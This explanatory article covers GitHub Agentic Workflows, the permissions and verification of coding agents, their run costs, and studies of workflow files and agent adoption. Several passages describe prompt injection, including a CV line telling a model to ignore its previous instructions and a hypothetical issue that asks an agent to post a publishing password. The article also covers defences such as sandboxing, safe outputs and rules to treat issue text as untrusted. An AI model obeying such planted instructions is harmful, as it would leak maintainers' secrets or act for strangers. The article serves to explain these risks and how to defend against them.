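# Agentic GitHub workflows and real-time verification of software-engineering agents

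## What changes when an AI agent works inside a code repository?

Microsoft's GitHub is the largest service where software developers store code and work on it together. Each project has a *repository*, which holds its files and a record of every change to them. AI coding agents, which are language models that can run commands and edit files, now do much of this work. According to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*, agents started more than 40% of the code changes that GitHub users proposed in September 2026, up from 17% in March.

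Developers often ask an agent for each change. In an *agentic workflow*, a developer instead describes a recurring task once in ordinary language, and an agent carries it out on a schedule or whenever a certain event occurs in the repository. *Real-time verification* means checking an agent during its run, early enough to block or correct an action before it takes effect. Researchers have mostly developed the two separately.

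### From a bug report to a merged fix

Suppose a small open-source library converts dates into text and crashes on 29 February. A user who encounters the crash opens an *issue*, a public post in the repository that describes a fault or requests a feature. One of the project's *maintainers*, the people with the right to change its code, reads the issue and decides to fix the fault.

GitHub recommends starting with a *branch*, a separate line of work that does not affect the default branch, the version everyone else uses. On the new branch, the maintainer corrects the faulty function and adds a test that runs it on 29 February. The maintainer records these edits in a *commit*, with a short message explaining them. GitHub advises developers to put one complete change in each commit so that they can later undo one change and keep the others. The maintainer then *pushes* the branch, which copies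 its commits to GitHub.

The maintainer then opens a *pull request*, a proposed set of code changes that other people review before it joins the default branch. Reviewers read a *diff*, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code, and comment on particular lines. The maintainer responds by pushing more commits, which are added to the pull request automatically. Meanwhile, automated tests run, and any failures appear on the same page. When the reviewers are satisfied, someone *merges* the pull request, which adds the branch's changes to the default branch. A project can turn on *branch protection*, settings that block a merge until, for example, a given number of reviewers or a particular team has approved it. If the fix turns out to be faulty, a maintainer can *revert* it with a new commit that reverses the edits.

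### Scripts, runners and keys

The automated tests are part of *continuous integration* (CI), the practice of automatically building and testing every change before a project accepts it. GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for CI and other automation, ran 3.26 billion times in September 2026, more than four times as often as a year earlier, as Kumari reports in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*.

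A developer sets up the automation in a file inside the repository. The file describes what GitHub calls a *workflow*, which starts when an *event* occurs and consists of one or more *jobs*, each made up of *steps*. For the date library, the event might be a new pull request, and the single job might have three steps: fetch the code, install the programming language, and run the tests. A server called a *runner* executes the steps in order. GitHub's own runners use a new virtual machine for every workflow run, so files from one run do not carry over to the next.

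Workflows need little authority to test code, but they need credentials to label issues, publish releases or install merged code on the servers that customers use. An *access token* is a string of characters that a program sends to a service to prove that it may act there. GitHub creates a token for each job. It works only in the repository that contains the workflow and expires when the job finishes, or after six hours at most on GitHub's own runners. Most actions a workflow takes with this token do not start further workflows, which keeps a workflow from triggering itself endlessly.

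Credentials for outside services, such as the password for publishing the date library, go into GitHub's store of *secrets*. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, a workflow can read a secret only if the workflow file names it, and a project can withhold some secrets until a human reviewer approves the job. GitHub also blanks out secrets in the logs of each run, but it does not guarantee this, because a program can print a secret in an altered form that the filter doesn't recognise.

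### An agent in place of the script

Anyone can read the commands in a conventional workflow file before it runs. A script may take different paths on different days, but its author wrote all of them. An AI agent chooses commands as it works, so no one can read them all beforehand.

An *agent* is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, reading the results and choosing its next step. A *tool call* is a structured request to run a command, read data or change something, with details such as which file to read. The model only produces text, so a surrounding program, the *harness*, carries out the request and adds the result to what the model reads next. This loop continues until the model stops or reaches a limit.

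The harness matters because it holds the permissions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of research on agents, analyzes the model, the harness, the environment, and the user or institution that delegates authority as one system. Zhu and Cai point out that a strong model may have no power to act, while a weak one may have broad credentials. How much damage an agent can do to the date library therefore depends heavily on which tokens and secrets its harness can use.

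Given the leap-day issue, an agent might search the code for "February", open two files, run the tests, discover that the crash starts in a third file and drop its first plan. Nobody could have specified that sequence beforehand, because each step depends on the result of the last. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* recommends agents for such problems, where developers can't predict the number of steps or fix a path in code. (Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "workflow" only for systems that follow predefined paths. What GitHub calls an agentic workflow contains an agent in Anthropic's sense.) Developers can still decide in advance which tools the agent has, what its token permits and how many rounds it may take, but the agent chooses the order and content of its tool calls during the run.

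Recurring tasks require a highly reliable agent. Zhu and Cai note that if an agent succeeds on a single run with probability *p*, and its failures are independent, it succeeds on *k* runs in a row with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. An agent that is right 95% of the time would complete twenty nightly runs without a mistake only about 36% of the time.

Many agents reach their tools through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Before MCP, every new data source needed a custom connection. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that a developer puts data behind an MCP server, and AI applications connect to it as clients. Servers can offer tools in the same way, so an agent that fixes code can also search a company's documents or query its database. The protocol defines how clients and servers exchange requests. Zhu and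 Cai write that, even after a July 2026 revision tightened authorisation, it does not establish that a tool is safe, that a server is trustworthy, or that the agent has no more access than it needs.

Unlike a script, an agent can also take orders from the material it works on. *Prompt injection* is text in that material that makes the agent follow someone else's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. In a repository, a stranger could report the leap-day crash and add a line asking whoever fixes it to post the project's publishing password in a reply. A human maintainer would ignore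 the line, but an agent might obey it.

The article's title refers to an older attack, in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Programmers can prevent that attack at its root by writing queries that keep commands and data apart, because databases process the two differently. A language model has no such division and predicts the next fragment of text from all the text before it, whether that came from its owner or a stranger. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever completely eliminate prompt injection, and advises designers to assume the worst case, in which an attacker can directly use every tool the agent has.

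One remedy in the article, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is to reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. On a public repository, a stranger can usually comment on an issue and propose a change from a *fork*, a personal copy of the repository, but cannot merge anything or read the secrets. An agent under the same restrictions could still propose a fix for the leap-day crash, but someone with more authority would have to accept it.

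### Two research directions at Microsoft

Microsoft Research published two short talks on 14 May 2026, in Season 2, Episode 4 of its Research Forum. One was about organising work between agents and people, and the other was about checking what agents do.

In Lara and de Halleux's *Introducing GitHub Agentic Workflows*, the engineer Peli de Halleux described a process that agents and people run together. An agent searches a repository on a schedule for problems such as duplicate code and writes a report. A developer reads the report and, if the findings look sound, starts a second agent that turns them into separate work items. Another agent assigns these to Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, which writes the code while a developer comments and reviews. The result is an ordinary pull request. De Halleux expects productivity gains to come from orderly processes like this and contrasts them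 with "swarms and chaos".

People make decisions at several points in this process, but the agents work alone between those points. De Halleux called agents "dangerous if they are left unattended" and warned that hostile text can enter through issues, pull requests and web queries. His team runs agents in a *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, with further layers of security around it. In the talk, he gave no measurements of how well these layers work. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reports that the product, GitHub Agentic Workflows, has since become generally available, with read-only access by default.

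In Lara and Sharma's *Introducing Interwhen*, Amit Sharma, a researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in India, argued that a verifier must examine an agent's intermediate actions as well as its final output. Agents can now use tool calls to send an email on someone's behalf, write to a company database or move a robot. Some of these changes are irreversible, so checking only the final output would catch them too late. Sharma wrote that both of the usual verifiers have limits. A second language model acting as judge may miss subtle errors, while formal verifiers, which test an output against exact logical rules, are reliable but have been confined to mathematics and code. His group built an open-source library, interwhen, in an attempt to bring formal checks to other kinds of task.

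Sharma's applications included customer service and travel booking, but he did not discuss agents that maintain repositories. De Halleux talked about containing agents and did not mention verifying their individual steps. Whether a repository needs such verification depends largely on how much of an agent's work people can undo.

### What a repository can and cannot take back

An agent's mistakes are relatively easy to catch and undo in a code repository. Zhu and Cai call software engineering unusually inspectable because the agent can work in isolation, the diff shows what it changed, tests check part of the intended behaviour, and developers can often reverse a failed change. If an agent's leap-day fix breaks the handling of ordinary dates, a reviewer may notice before the merge, and a maintainer can revert the fix afterwards. But somebody still has to detect the error. Tests may miss it,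 and those the agent wrote may reflect the same misunderstanding as its code.

Other actions leave traces that a revert cannot remove. If the agent commits the publishing password by mistake, GitHub warns that reverting the commit leaves the password in the repository's history. Maintainers can rewrite the history, but according to GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository*, the password may survive in forks, cached pages, pull requests and the *clones* that colleagues keep on their own computers. A colleague with an old clone can also push the password back by accident. GitHub therefore tells maintainers to cancel or replace the password first, which stops a thief from using it again but does not undo any harm already done.

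A published package is hard to withdraw for a different reason: other people's software may come to rely on it. On npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, nobody can alter a version after publication or reuse its number. The owner of a new package can withdraw it within 72 hours if no other package in the registry depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. If it doesn't meet these conditions, the owner can only attach a warning. Withdrawing a package also doesn't remove it from computers that have already installed it.

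Even a comment on an issue can have lasting effects. A maintainer can delete it, but GitHub may already have emailed it to everyone following the discussion. Zhu and Cai observe that posts and messages change other people's surroundings, and that benchmarks run on replica websites leave those people out. So a good score on such a benchmark is weak evidence about what an agent should be free to post in public.

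It can be hard to tell from a single tool call which of the two kinds of action an agent is taking. A merge is reversible, but some projects have a workflow that sends merged code straight to customers. Reading a configuration file and posting a comment may each be harmless, but an agent that does one and then the other can publish a password. Zhu and Cai make the general point that a series of permitted calls can produce a forbidden result.

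The timing of a check therefore matters as much as its thoroughness. A reviewer can safely examine a commit on a branch hours after the agent makes it, but a package release or public comment has to be checked before it is published. Sharma's system lets reversible tool calls proceed while the verifiers work, and interrupts the agent only if they find an error. Holding every call until a person approved it would be safer, but would lose most of the benefit of an agent that runs overnight. Anyone who lets an agent change a repository has to decide beforehand who checks what, and when.

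## How does an agent get from a repository event to a proposed change?

On GitHub, a developer can assign an issue to an agent, call an agent from an ordinary Actions workflow, or write a GitHub Agentic Workflow. These arrangements differ in who starts the run, whose credentials the agent uses and what the run produces.

### Assigning, scripting or writing a workflow

The maintainer of the date library could open the leap-day issue and assign it to Copilot, as they would to a colleague. Copilot then posts updates as it works and opens a pull request, according to GitHub's *ResearchPlanAssignOps*, a guide to dividing work between agents and people. The maintainer can instead give the issue to Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's Codex through Agent HQ, GitHub's service for running other companies' agents. A person starts each of these runs. Copilot acts under its own GitHub login, with repository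 access that GitHub provides. Agent sessions use credits from a Copilot plan, and companies pool those credits across their developers, according to Tech Times' *GitHub Copilot Billing Switches to Token Costs Today* (2026).

Copilot, Claude and Codex also have command-line versions, which a developer can run as a step in a conventional workflow so that every new issue or failed test starts the agent automatically. The agent runs inside the job and may be able to use the job's access token, any secrets the workflow file passes to it, and the model's API key. If the token permits writing, the agent can post a comment, push a commit or even merge a change without anyone reviewing it. GitHub warned in February 2026 that this approach often gives agents more permission than the task requires, though it was promoting its own alternative at the time.

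In that alternative, GitHub Agentic Workflows, a schedule or an event also starts the run, but by default the agent's token is read-only, so the agent can't post a comment or push a commit itself. It submits a description of each proposed change, and a separate job with its own permissions makes only the kinds of change the developer listed in advance. GitHub calls this mechanism *safe outputs*. A run typically ends with a new issue, a comment, a label or a pull request.

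KDnuggets' *Getting Started with GitHub Agentic Workflows* likens assigning an issue to handing off a task, and an agentic workflow to a habit built into the repository. The distinction is becoming less sharp. On 28 October 2026 GitHub announced Copilot Automations, which El Español's *GitHub refuerza Copilot combinando modelos de IA y reforzando su infraestructura* (2026) describes as reusable agent tasks with controls on their environment, actions and cost. The same day, GitHub (2026) presented project automations in its Copilot app for repeatable jobs, such as making a promotional video for each new feature. But an agentic workflow is a file in the repository, so colleagues can review changes to the agent's instructions as they would changes to the code.

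### From a text file to a pull request

A developer stores an agentic workflow as a Markdown file in the same folder as the repository's other Actions workflows. The file begins with a configuration header, which GitHub calls *frontmatter*. The header specifies the trigger, permissions, tools and allowed outputs in YAML, the format conventional workflows use. In the body below, the developer describes the task in ordinary language.

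GitHub's introductory example is a daily status report. The workflow file's header schedules one run a day and gives the agent read access to the code, issues and pull requests. The only output it allows is a new issue with a fixed title prefix and the label "report". The body contains instructions to cover recent activity, progress towards the project's goals and next steps for the maintainers. GitHub suggests that developers have a coding agent draft the file and then review it themselves. De Halleux said in his talk that people would write these files through an agent, possibly from a phone.

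GitHub Actions can't run the Markdown file directly, so the developer first compiles it with `gh aw compile`. This command checks the configuration and generates a lock file, ending in `.lock.yml`, which is an ordinary Actions workflow with GitHub's protective steps built in. The lock file also specifies the exact version of each outside component, so tampering with a later version can't affect the workflow. The developer commits both files to the default branch. Anyone who later changes the trigger or permissions in the Markdown file's header has to compile again, because GitHub runs the lock file.

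At the scheduled time or when the event occurs, GitHub starts a runner, and the agent begins work inside a sandbox. It reads the repository, calls tools and decides what to report. The agent doesn't have permission to create the issue, so it writes a request to a file that the run saves. A threat-detection job scans the request for signs of an attack. If the scan finds nothing suspicious, another job with write permission creates the issue. A developer who wants to try a workflow first can add the setting `staged: true`, which shows every output without writing anything to the repository, according to GitHub's product page.

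One sample report, from 9 February 2026, covered 1,737 commits by 16 contributors, 190 new issues, 100 closed issues, and 93 new pull requests, 50 of which maintainers had merged. Few maintainers could read all of that every morning, but the report is useful only if the agent picks out the right items.

A workflow that repairs code follows the same route. When a user reports the leap-day crash, the new issue triggers the run. The agent edits the code inside its sandbox and runs the tests, and the final job opens a pull request with the result. GitHub said in its February announcement that agentic workflows never merge pull requests automatically and that a person must review and approve them.

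### A short workflow, line by line

Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues (2026), in *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows*, studied 1,248 of these Markdown files and reproduced a short one from `kubestellar/console`, the repository of an open-source tool for managing clusters of servers. The project uses labels to show the state of each issue. When someone assigns an issue to Copilot, the workflow is supposed to mark the issue as accepted and in progress. The header contains these lines:

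| Line in the header | What it does |
|---|---|
| `# Auto-Triage Workflow` … | Explains the file's purpose to human readers. GitHub ignores lines that start with `#`. |
| `on: issues: types: [assigned]` | Starts a run whenever someone assigns an issue, whoever the assignee is. |
| `permissions: issues: write` | Gives the workflow direct permission to change issues, in place of the read-only default. |
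| `safe-outputs:` | Introduces the changes that the agent may propose, and settings for reporting on runs. |
| `report-failure-as-issue: false` | Stops GitHub from opening a new issue when a run fails. |
| `noop: false` | Turns off the message that an agent can otherwise file when it finds nothing to do. |
| `add-labels: max: 3` | Lets the agent propose up to three labels per run. |

The workflow doesn't specify an agent, so it uses Copilot, the default. In the workflow's body, the developers ask the agent to add the labels `triage/accepted` and `ai-processing` only if the assignee's login is exactly "Copilot" and the issue has the label `ai-fix-requested`. The agent should do nothing if the issue already has `triage/accepted`, and it should never post a comment.

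The write permission is the most questionable line. The agent doesn't need it, because the separate safe-outputs job adds the labels with its own permission. InfoQ reports that GitHub's protections do not cover direct write permissions, so if the agent also has a tool that can use the write permission, it could comment on an issue or close it. The only restriction on commenting is an instruction in the body. The header also allows three labels when the task needs only two, and it doesn't restrict which ones the agent may choose.

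The trigger is also broader than the task, so the agent starts even when someone assigns an issue to a human colleague. It must then work out that it should do nothing. The whole task consists of exact conditions, so a conventional script could do it without a model. An agent would be more useful for deciding whether a new issue describes a fault or asks a question, because no developer can write a complete rule for that.

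### Chains of agents and people

Larger jobs pass through several agents. Lara and de Halleux presented one such chain, which runs from scheduled research to merged code. GitHub's guide illustrates the same chain with go-fan, a workflow that GitHub runs on its own code.

Every weekday, go-fan picks one of the project's outside libraries and compares how the project uses it with the library's recommended practice. It records which libraries it has covered so that it eventually covers them all. In the guide's example, the agent reports on a Monday morning about cobra, a library for building command-line programs, and recommends several improvements. A developer reads the report and that afternoon types `/plan` in a comment, optionally with a note on what to prioritise. This starts a planning agent, which can create up to five issues under one tracking issue. It writes each issue for a coding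 agent, with an objective, the files to change, the steps to take and a test of whether the work is finished.

For cobra, the planner creates three issues, and two go to Copilot, which opens a separate pull request for each. On Tuesday the developer reviews the pull requests, asks for adjustments and merges them. GitHub closes the tracking issue once all three issues are resolved. The chain can mix models from different companies. For example, go-fan runs on Claude, while Copilot writes the code.

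The guide calls every transition between phases a human checkpoint, but developers can remove some of them. In de Halleux's version, an agent called IssueMonster finds issues labeled "cookie" and hands them to Copilot. The guide also lists a workflow that searches for duplicate code, the task in de Halleux's example, and assigns its findings directly to Copilot. With direct assignment, no person makes a decision until the pull request arrives, after an agent has already written code for every false alarm. The guide recommends this shortcut only for narrow, well-defined tasks. It also notes that the full chain is slower, since developers have to read both the research and the planned issues, and that research agents produce false positives.

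Agents can work together without triggering one another. Khelifi and colleagues describe three workflows in `dotnet/runtime`, which holds the core of .NET, Microsoft's software development platform. Every twelve hours, one agent investigates failures in the automated tests and files issues about them. Another reads those issues and tries to fix the faults, opening draft pull requests or, when it can't work out a fix, asking the developers responsible for that part of the code. Once a day, a third agent reviews the other two agents' work and the maintainers' comments on it, then proposes changes to those agents' instructions. The three run on separate schedules and communicate through issues, pull requests and the records of earlier runs.

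In one case, maintainers rejected an agent's change to a cryptography test specific to one operating system or type of machine. The third agent then proposed a rule that such cases should go to experts in that area. It failed to push the change, so the workflow saved the proposal as an issue, and the project later adopted the rule through a reviewed pull request. In this project, agents help write the instructions for future agents, but a person has to accept each revision. Khelifi and colleagues caution that one project doesn't show how common such arrangements are.

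In an April slide deck, GitHub (2026) put the gain from automation at 100 to 1,000 times, compared with 10 times for a single developer working with an agent. The slides contain no measurements to support these figures.

### From research project to general release

GitHub Agentic Workflows began at GitHub Next, the company's research group, in collaboration with Microsoft Research and Microsoft's Azure Core Upstream team. GitHub released it as a technical preview on 13 February 2026, with the code under an open-source licence. Developers could already start runs by hand or from repository events, schedules or comments, and could choose among agents from several companies.

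The public preview followed on 11 June. In the announcement, GitHub highlighted protections including a filter on the content an agent may read, a firewall around the agent and the threat-detection job. GitHub also changed how Copilot use in workflows is authorised and billed. Until then, a developer had to create a *personal access token*, a credential for one person's account that can remain valid for a long time, and store it as a secret in the repository. Anyone who stole it could act as that person. According to GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026), a workflow can now use the temporary token that GitHub creates for each job, and GitHub bills the organisation for runs in repositories it owns. Spending limits for individual users therefore no longer apply to these runs. Developers who choose Claude or Codex still need a separate key and pay that provider.

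GitHub announced the general availability of Agentic Workflows on 28 October. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, reports that the product now works in every repository on github.com, on both free and paid plans. With the release, companies can now run agents on their own servers and choose models according to the type and difficulty of the task. They can also isolate an agent in its own small virtual machine, though GitHub's product page still listed this option as a preview in late November. By mid-November, GitHub had not disclosed how many projects had adopted the workflows since the release.

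### What the runs cost

Budget controls became more important as Copilot's pricing changed. In February a run with default settings used two "premium requests" from a user's Copilot plan, one for the agent's work and one for the check on its proposals, however long the agent took. On 1 June GitHub replaced these requests with AI Credits, worth one cent each, and began charging for the *tokens* that a model reads and writes. A token in this sense is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, and is unrelated to an access token. A long run now costs more than a short one, and according to GitHub's documentation, the running time of the workflow's jobs counts separately.

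By default, GitHub limits an agentic workflow to 1,000 credits, or $10, per run. A second default limit appeared on the product page by late November: once a workflow has used 5,000 credits in 24 hours, GitHub skips the agent. These limits guard against runaway spending, but they are high for routine work. On the product page, GitHub shows six example runs of a workflow that sorts new issues. Five of them cost between 25 and 39 cents each. The sixth made 44 calls to the model and cost about a dollar, 39% of the total for all six, before it reached a lower limit set by the workflow's owner.

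GitHub studied these costs in its own repositories from April 2026 onwards. Its engineers wanted to compare runs on different models, so they calculated a weighted total for each run, which they called effective tokens:

*ET* = *m*(*I* + 0.1*C* + 4*O*)

Here *I* is the number of new tokens the model reads, *C* the number it rereads from a cheaper temporary store, and *O* the number it writes. The multiplier *m* reflects the model's price and is 0.25 for Claude Haiku, 1 for Claude Sonnet and 5 for Claude Opus. If an agent reads 100,000 new tokens and 300,000 stored ones and writes 10,000, the run comes to 170,000 effective tokens on Sonnet, 850,000 on Opus and 42,500 on Haiku.

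The engineers built one agentic workflow to find expensive runs and another to suggest savings. Consumption fell by 19% to 62% in the five improved workflows that they judged to have enough runs for a comparison. The largest saving came from a workflow that sorts new issues, which ran almost seven times a day on average. Its agent had been using many turns to fetch the issue's details and labels, so the engineers had ordinary commands collect these before the agent started. Consumption fell by 43% in a workflow that checks every pull request for security problems, largely because it no longer calls the model when a pull request doesn't change security-sensitive files.

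These were before-and-after comparisons on live projects, where the work changed from week to week. Consumption in one workflow rose by 5% after the changes, probably because the share of large pull requests it handled had grown from 39% to 65%. The engineers also had no direct measure of whether the agents' work stayed equally good. Their only evidence was that, in one workflow they examined closely, signs such as the number of turns per run remained stable.

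A restriction can waste an agent's turns if a developer sets it wrongly. In one workflow, the agent was supposed to run GitHub's compiler on test files, but the sandbox allowed the command only for files in a different location, so it blocked every attempt. The agent then spent 64 turns reading source code to work out what the compiler would have reported. Correcting the list of permitted commands fixed the problem.

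### Continuous AI and its limits

GitHub calls this regular use of agents throughout software development *Continuous AI*, after continuous integration and *continuous deployment*, in which a project automatically releases each change that passes its tests. GitHub's examples include agents that repeatedly sort issues, update documentation, simplify code, add tests, investigate failures and report on a project's health. These tasks recur but require judgement, so developers struggle to script them.

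GitHub advises developers not to use agentic workflows for building, testing and releasing software. Those steps should be *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always leads to the same result. If the date library's tests pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday, the maintainer needs to know that something in the code or its environment has changed. If an agent ran the tests, the results might differ only because it chose different commands. Releasing software this way would be even riskier, because the job would need the project's publishing password and, as the npm rules show, a faulty package can be hard to withdraw.

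When one of these steps fails, an agent can still help by reading the logs of the failed test, looking for the cause and proposing a fix. The maintainers continue to use their ordinary tests to judge whether the fix works. GitHub recommends that teams start with comments, drafts and reports, which do little harm if they are wrong, and let agents open pull requests later.

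## What do developers ask these agents to do?

Khelifi and colleagues published a study in September 2026 of what developers write in their workflow files. GitHub Agentic Workflows was still in preview then, so the study describes early adopters.

### How the study chose its files

Every lock file that GitHub's compiler produces contains a sentence saying that it was generated automatically. Khelifi and colleagues searched GitHub for that sentence and found 4,533 workflows in 1,528 repositories. They kept only repositories with at least ten stars, a common way to exclude toy projects, which left 1,435 workflows in 365 repositories. They traced each workflow to its source Markdown file. They then removed duplicates, 29 files without instructions, and 18 files that were not in English, leaving 1,248 Markdown files in 276 repositories.

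Two of the researchers read a random sample of 294 files and sorted the instructions into 42 types, grouped in ten categories. A file could contain many types. Before comparing their labels, the two agreed on 83.61% of their decisions about whether a type appeared in a file. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61, at the bottom of the range usually called substantial. They disagreed most about instructions to use local files and commands, which one researcher found in 145 files and the other in 81. They settled their differences by discussion. They also set aside six files they couldn't label, so the percentages refer to the remaining 288.

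The researchers also had three language models label the same files. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, matching the settled labels in 86.81% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.715. But it often assigned labels that the files didn't support. It labeled 174 files as containing background knowledge about the subject, while the researchers labeled only 98 that way.

### More investigation than coding

Nearly all the labelled files, 97.6%, state a task. The most common kind is an investigation:

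| Task | Share of files | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate a failure or question | 51.7% | Explain why each automated check on a pull request failed, and suggest a remedy |
| Change code, documentation or other files | 33.3% | Add recent changes that are missing from the project's changelog |
| Review existing work | 25.0% | Assess the repository's specification documents |
| Run tests, builds or other checks | 20.8% | Check that the agent can reach GitHub's tools under a given policy |
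| Manage issues and pull requests | 17.4% | Label new issues and remove labels that do not fit |

Developers also specify what a run should produce. They ask for a new issue or discussion in 41.7% of files, and for a comment or review on an existing one in 39.6%. They ask for a change to the repository itself, such as a commit or pull request, in only 29.9%. In about half, they ask for a small action such as adding a label, closing an issue or reporting that there is nothing to do. Most of this output can't break the software, but maintainers still have to read it.

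Each file in the sample counts once, so a project with twenty workflows counts twenty times as much as a project with one. Some files are GitHub's own tests of the product, which probably inflate the share of workflows that run checks. In one, the agent has to fetch the titles of exactly two merged pull requests just to show that the connection works.

Developers write much of the procedure themselves and leave the agent to exercise judgement within each step. The median file has 556.5 words of instructions, in addition to 58 lines of header, and the longest has 10,551 words. In 88.2% of files, developers prescribe an order of steps, and in 87.2% they tell the agent what to do if some condition holds. In one workflow that validates a documentation website, for example, the agent must read the logs, then open an issue if publication failed or test the site if it succeeded. In another, which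 writes a weekly news review, the agent must submit its work by minute 42 because of a hard deadline at minute 45.

### What a missing safety instruction means

Safety instructions are much rarer and appear in 25.0% of the labelled files. In 13.9%, developers restrict where the agent may run or what it may reach. In 7.3% they tell it to protect secrets or personal data, and in 6.3% they ask it to handle security weaknesses, which can mean just looking for them in the project's code. In 9.4%, or 27 files, they address prompt injection. In one of these, from a Microsoft Azure repository, they tell the agent to treat the text of issues and comments as untrusted and never to carry out arbitrary instructions found there.

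The other nine in ten workflows may still have protections, because Khelifi and colleagues labelled only the prose in each file and ignored the header and any imported instructions. Many limits are set in the header, and GitHub's platform applies others by default, including the read-only token. For example, a workflow in `dotnet/aspnetcore`, Microsoft's web framework, includes a prose instruction to post at most one comment, and its header sets the same maximum for the job that posts comments. The limit would still hold if the developers deleted the instruction. In the `kubestellar/console` workflow, by contrast, the ban on comments appears only in the prose.

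A safety instruction does not guarantee protection either. The model reads the sentence about untrusted issues alongside whatever an attacker has written, so David C's argument that models do not separate commands from data applies here too. The study did not test whether such sentences change what agents do.

They might still be useful where a header can't help. Suppose the date library has an agent that may only add labels. A hostile issue can't make it publish a password, but might cause it to label a serious security report as trivial. The header can limit the agent to certain labels but can't determine which one is right. Khelifi and colleagues recommend setting firm limits in the header and using prose for conditions that require judgement. Developers should keep the two consistent where a rule appears in both.

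### Instructions that keep changing

Developers revise these files long after writing them. Khelifi and colleagues followed 348 files in 43 repositories, each with at least 120 days between its first and last observed change. In the fourth month, developers updated 78.2% of them. That share would be lower for workflows in general, because the group excludes files that nobody changed after creation.

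Rewriting was heaviest early on, with the median project changing 31.2 lines for every 100 lines of workflow text in the first month and 5.6 in the second. Edits that touched only the header rose from 36.7% of all changes in the first month to 71.7% in the fourth. The researchers suggest this may be because schedules, permissions and tools need adjusting even when the task stays the same. A reviewer who skims these edits as routine maintenance could miss one that gives the agent more power.

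In `dotnet/runtime`, an agent proposes changes to the instructions of the agents that find and repair test failures. It can also suggest edits to those agents' shared guidance on writing issues. It uses an issue to track the period it has already reviewed, so each daily run can continue from the last.

On 29 July 2026 the maintainers merged its rule that experts should handle certain cryptography tests. Reviewing such a rule differs from reviewing a code fix because a faulty rule can affect every later run, not just one part of the program. The project's ordinary tests may catch a faulty fix, but they are unlikely to show whether an agent should have asked for help.

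### Instructions from another repository

Of the 365 projects with at least ten stars, 108 (29.6%) had at least one workflow based on instructions in a Markdown file from another repository. Reusing instructions saves work, but it makes the other repository a *dependency*, something outside the project that its behaviour relies on.

Suppose the date library borrows a larger project's workflow for sorting issues. At first the agent only adds labels. Months later, the larger project's developers change the workflow file so that their agent also closes issues that lack steps to reproduce the fault. When the date library's maintainer updates to the new version and recompiles, the library's agent starts closing its users' reports too, even though nobody working on the library decided that it should.

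Software developers already face this problem with ordinary code libraries, where an update can break programs that use the library. Changes in prose can be harder to notice. Replacing "suggest closing" with "close" doesn't add a line to the file, and about a third of the changes that Khelifi and colleagues examined left the number of lines unchanged. They advise projects to pin the exact version they use and to read the changes before recompiling. Reviewers should look for new permissions, tools, costs or outputs, as well as new tasks.

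### How common coding agents have become

Agentic workflows account for a small part of the work that agents do on GitHub. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the annual report that gave the 40% figure for September, covers agents of every kind. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents drafted 110 million pull requests that month, about six times as many as in March. GitHub linked the rise to better models, better tools and more agents running in the cloud. The count doesn't measure whether the code was useful.

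In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of agents in 128,018 active projects, each with at least ten stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. These traces included instruction files, commits listing an agent as co-author, and characteristic branch names. In February 2026, the researchers estimated that 22.20% to 28.66% of the projects had used an agent. The higher figure allows for projects where agents left no visible trace. The same group had estimated the share at 15% to 19% in mid-October 2025, in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026).

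Agent use is far more common in newer projects. A follow-up by the same group, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), applied the same method to 12,794 projects created after late August 2025. By early April 2026, 71.83% to 76.15% of them showed signs of agents, compared with 26.46% to 32.89% of the older projects. Among projects that used agents, about 40% of the newer ones had agent contributions in more than a fifth of their commits, twice the proportion among older ones.

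Part of this gap may come from how the projects were selected. A project less than eight months old has to grow quickly to reach 100 commits and 5,000 lines, which agents help with. Many of the newer projects are also tools for building or using AI agents, and their developers are likely to use agents themselves. But the method misses some agent use, because developers can turn off the marks that agents leave. The median commit with no sign of an agent added 10 lines of code in the older projects and 29 in the newer ones, a size that Robbes and colleagues consider implausible for people working without agents.

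Khelifi and colleagues found agentic workflows in 365 projects with at least ten stars, while Robbes and colleagues detected coding agents in more than 33,000 of the older projects alone. The two studies used different filters, but projects with agentic workflows appear to be roughly a hundredth as common as projects that use coding agents.

Use also varies by programming language. According to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), a Japanese report on GitHub's figures, AI had a detectable part in about 40% to 44% of merged pull requests in TypeScript, Python and Rust, but only 21% to 34% in Java, C# and C++. Robbes and colleagues found Rust unusually common in new projects. They point out that its compiler checks code strictly and explains errors in detail, which gives an agent useful feedback.

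How researchers detect agents affects which ones they find. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched records of more than 180 million repositories and identified 850,157 commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Searching only for commits under Claude's own account would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Codex hardly appeared among the commits, although it was the most common agent in a separate collection of pull requests. That collection missed 79% of the projects with Claude Code commits.

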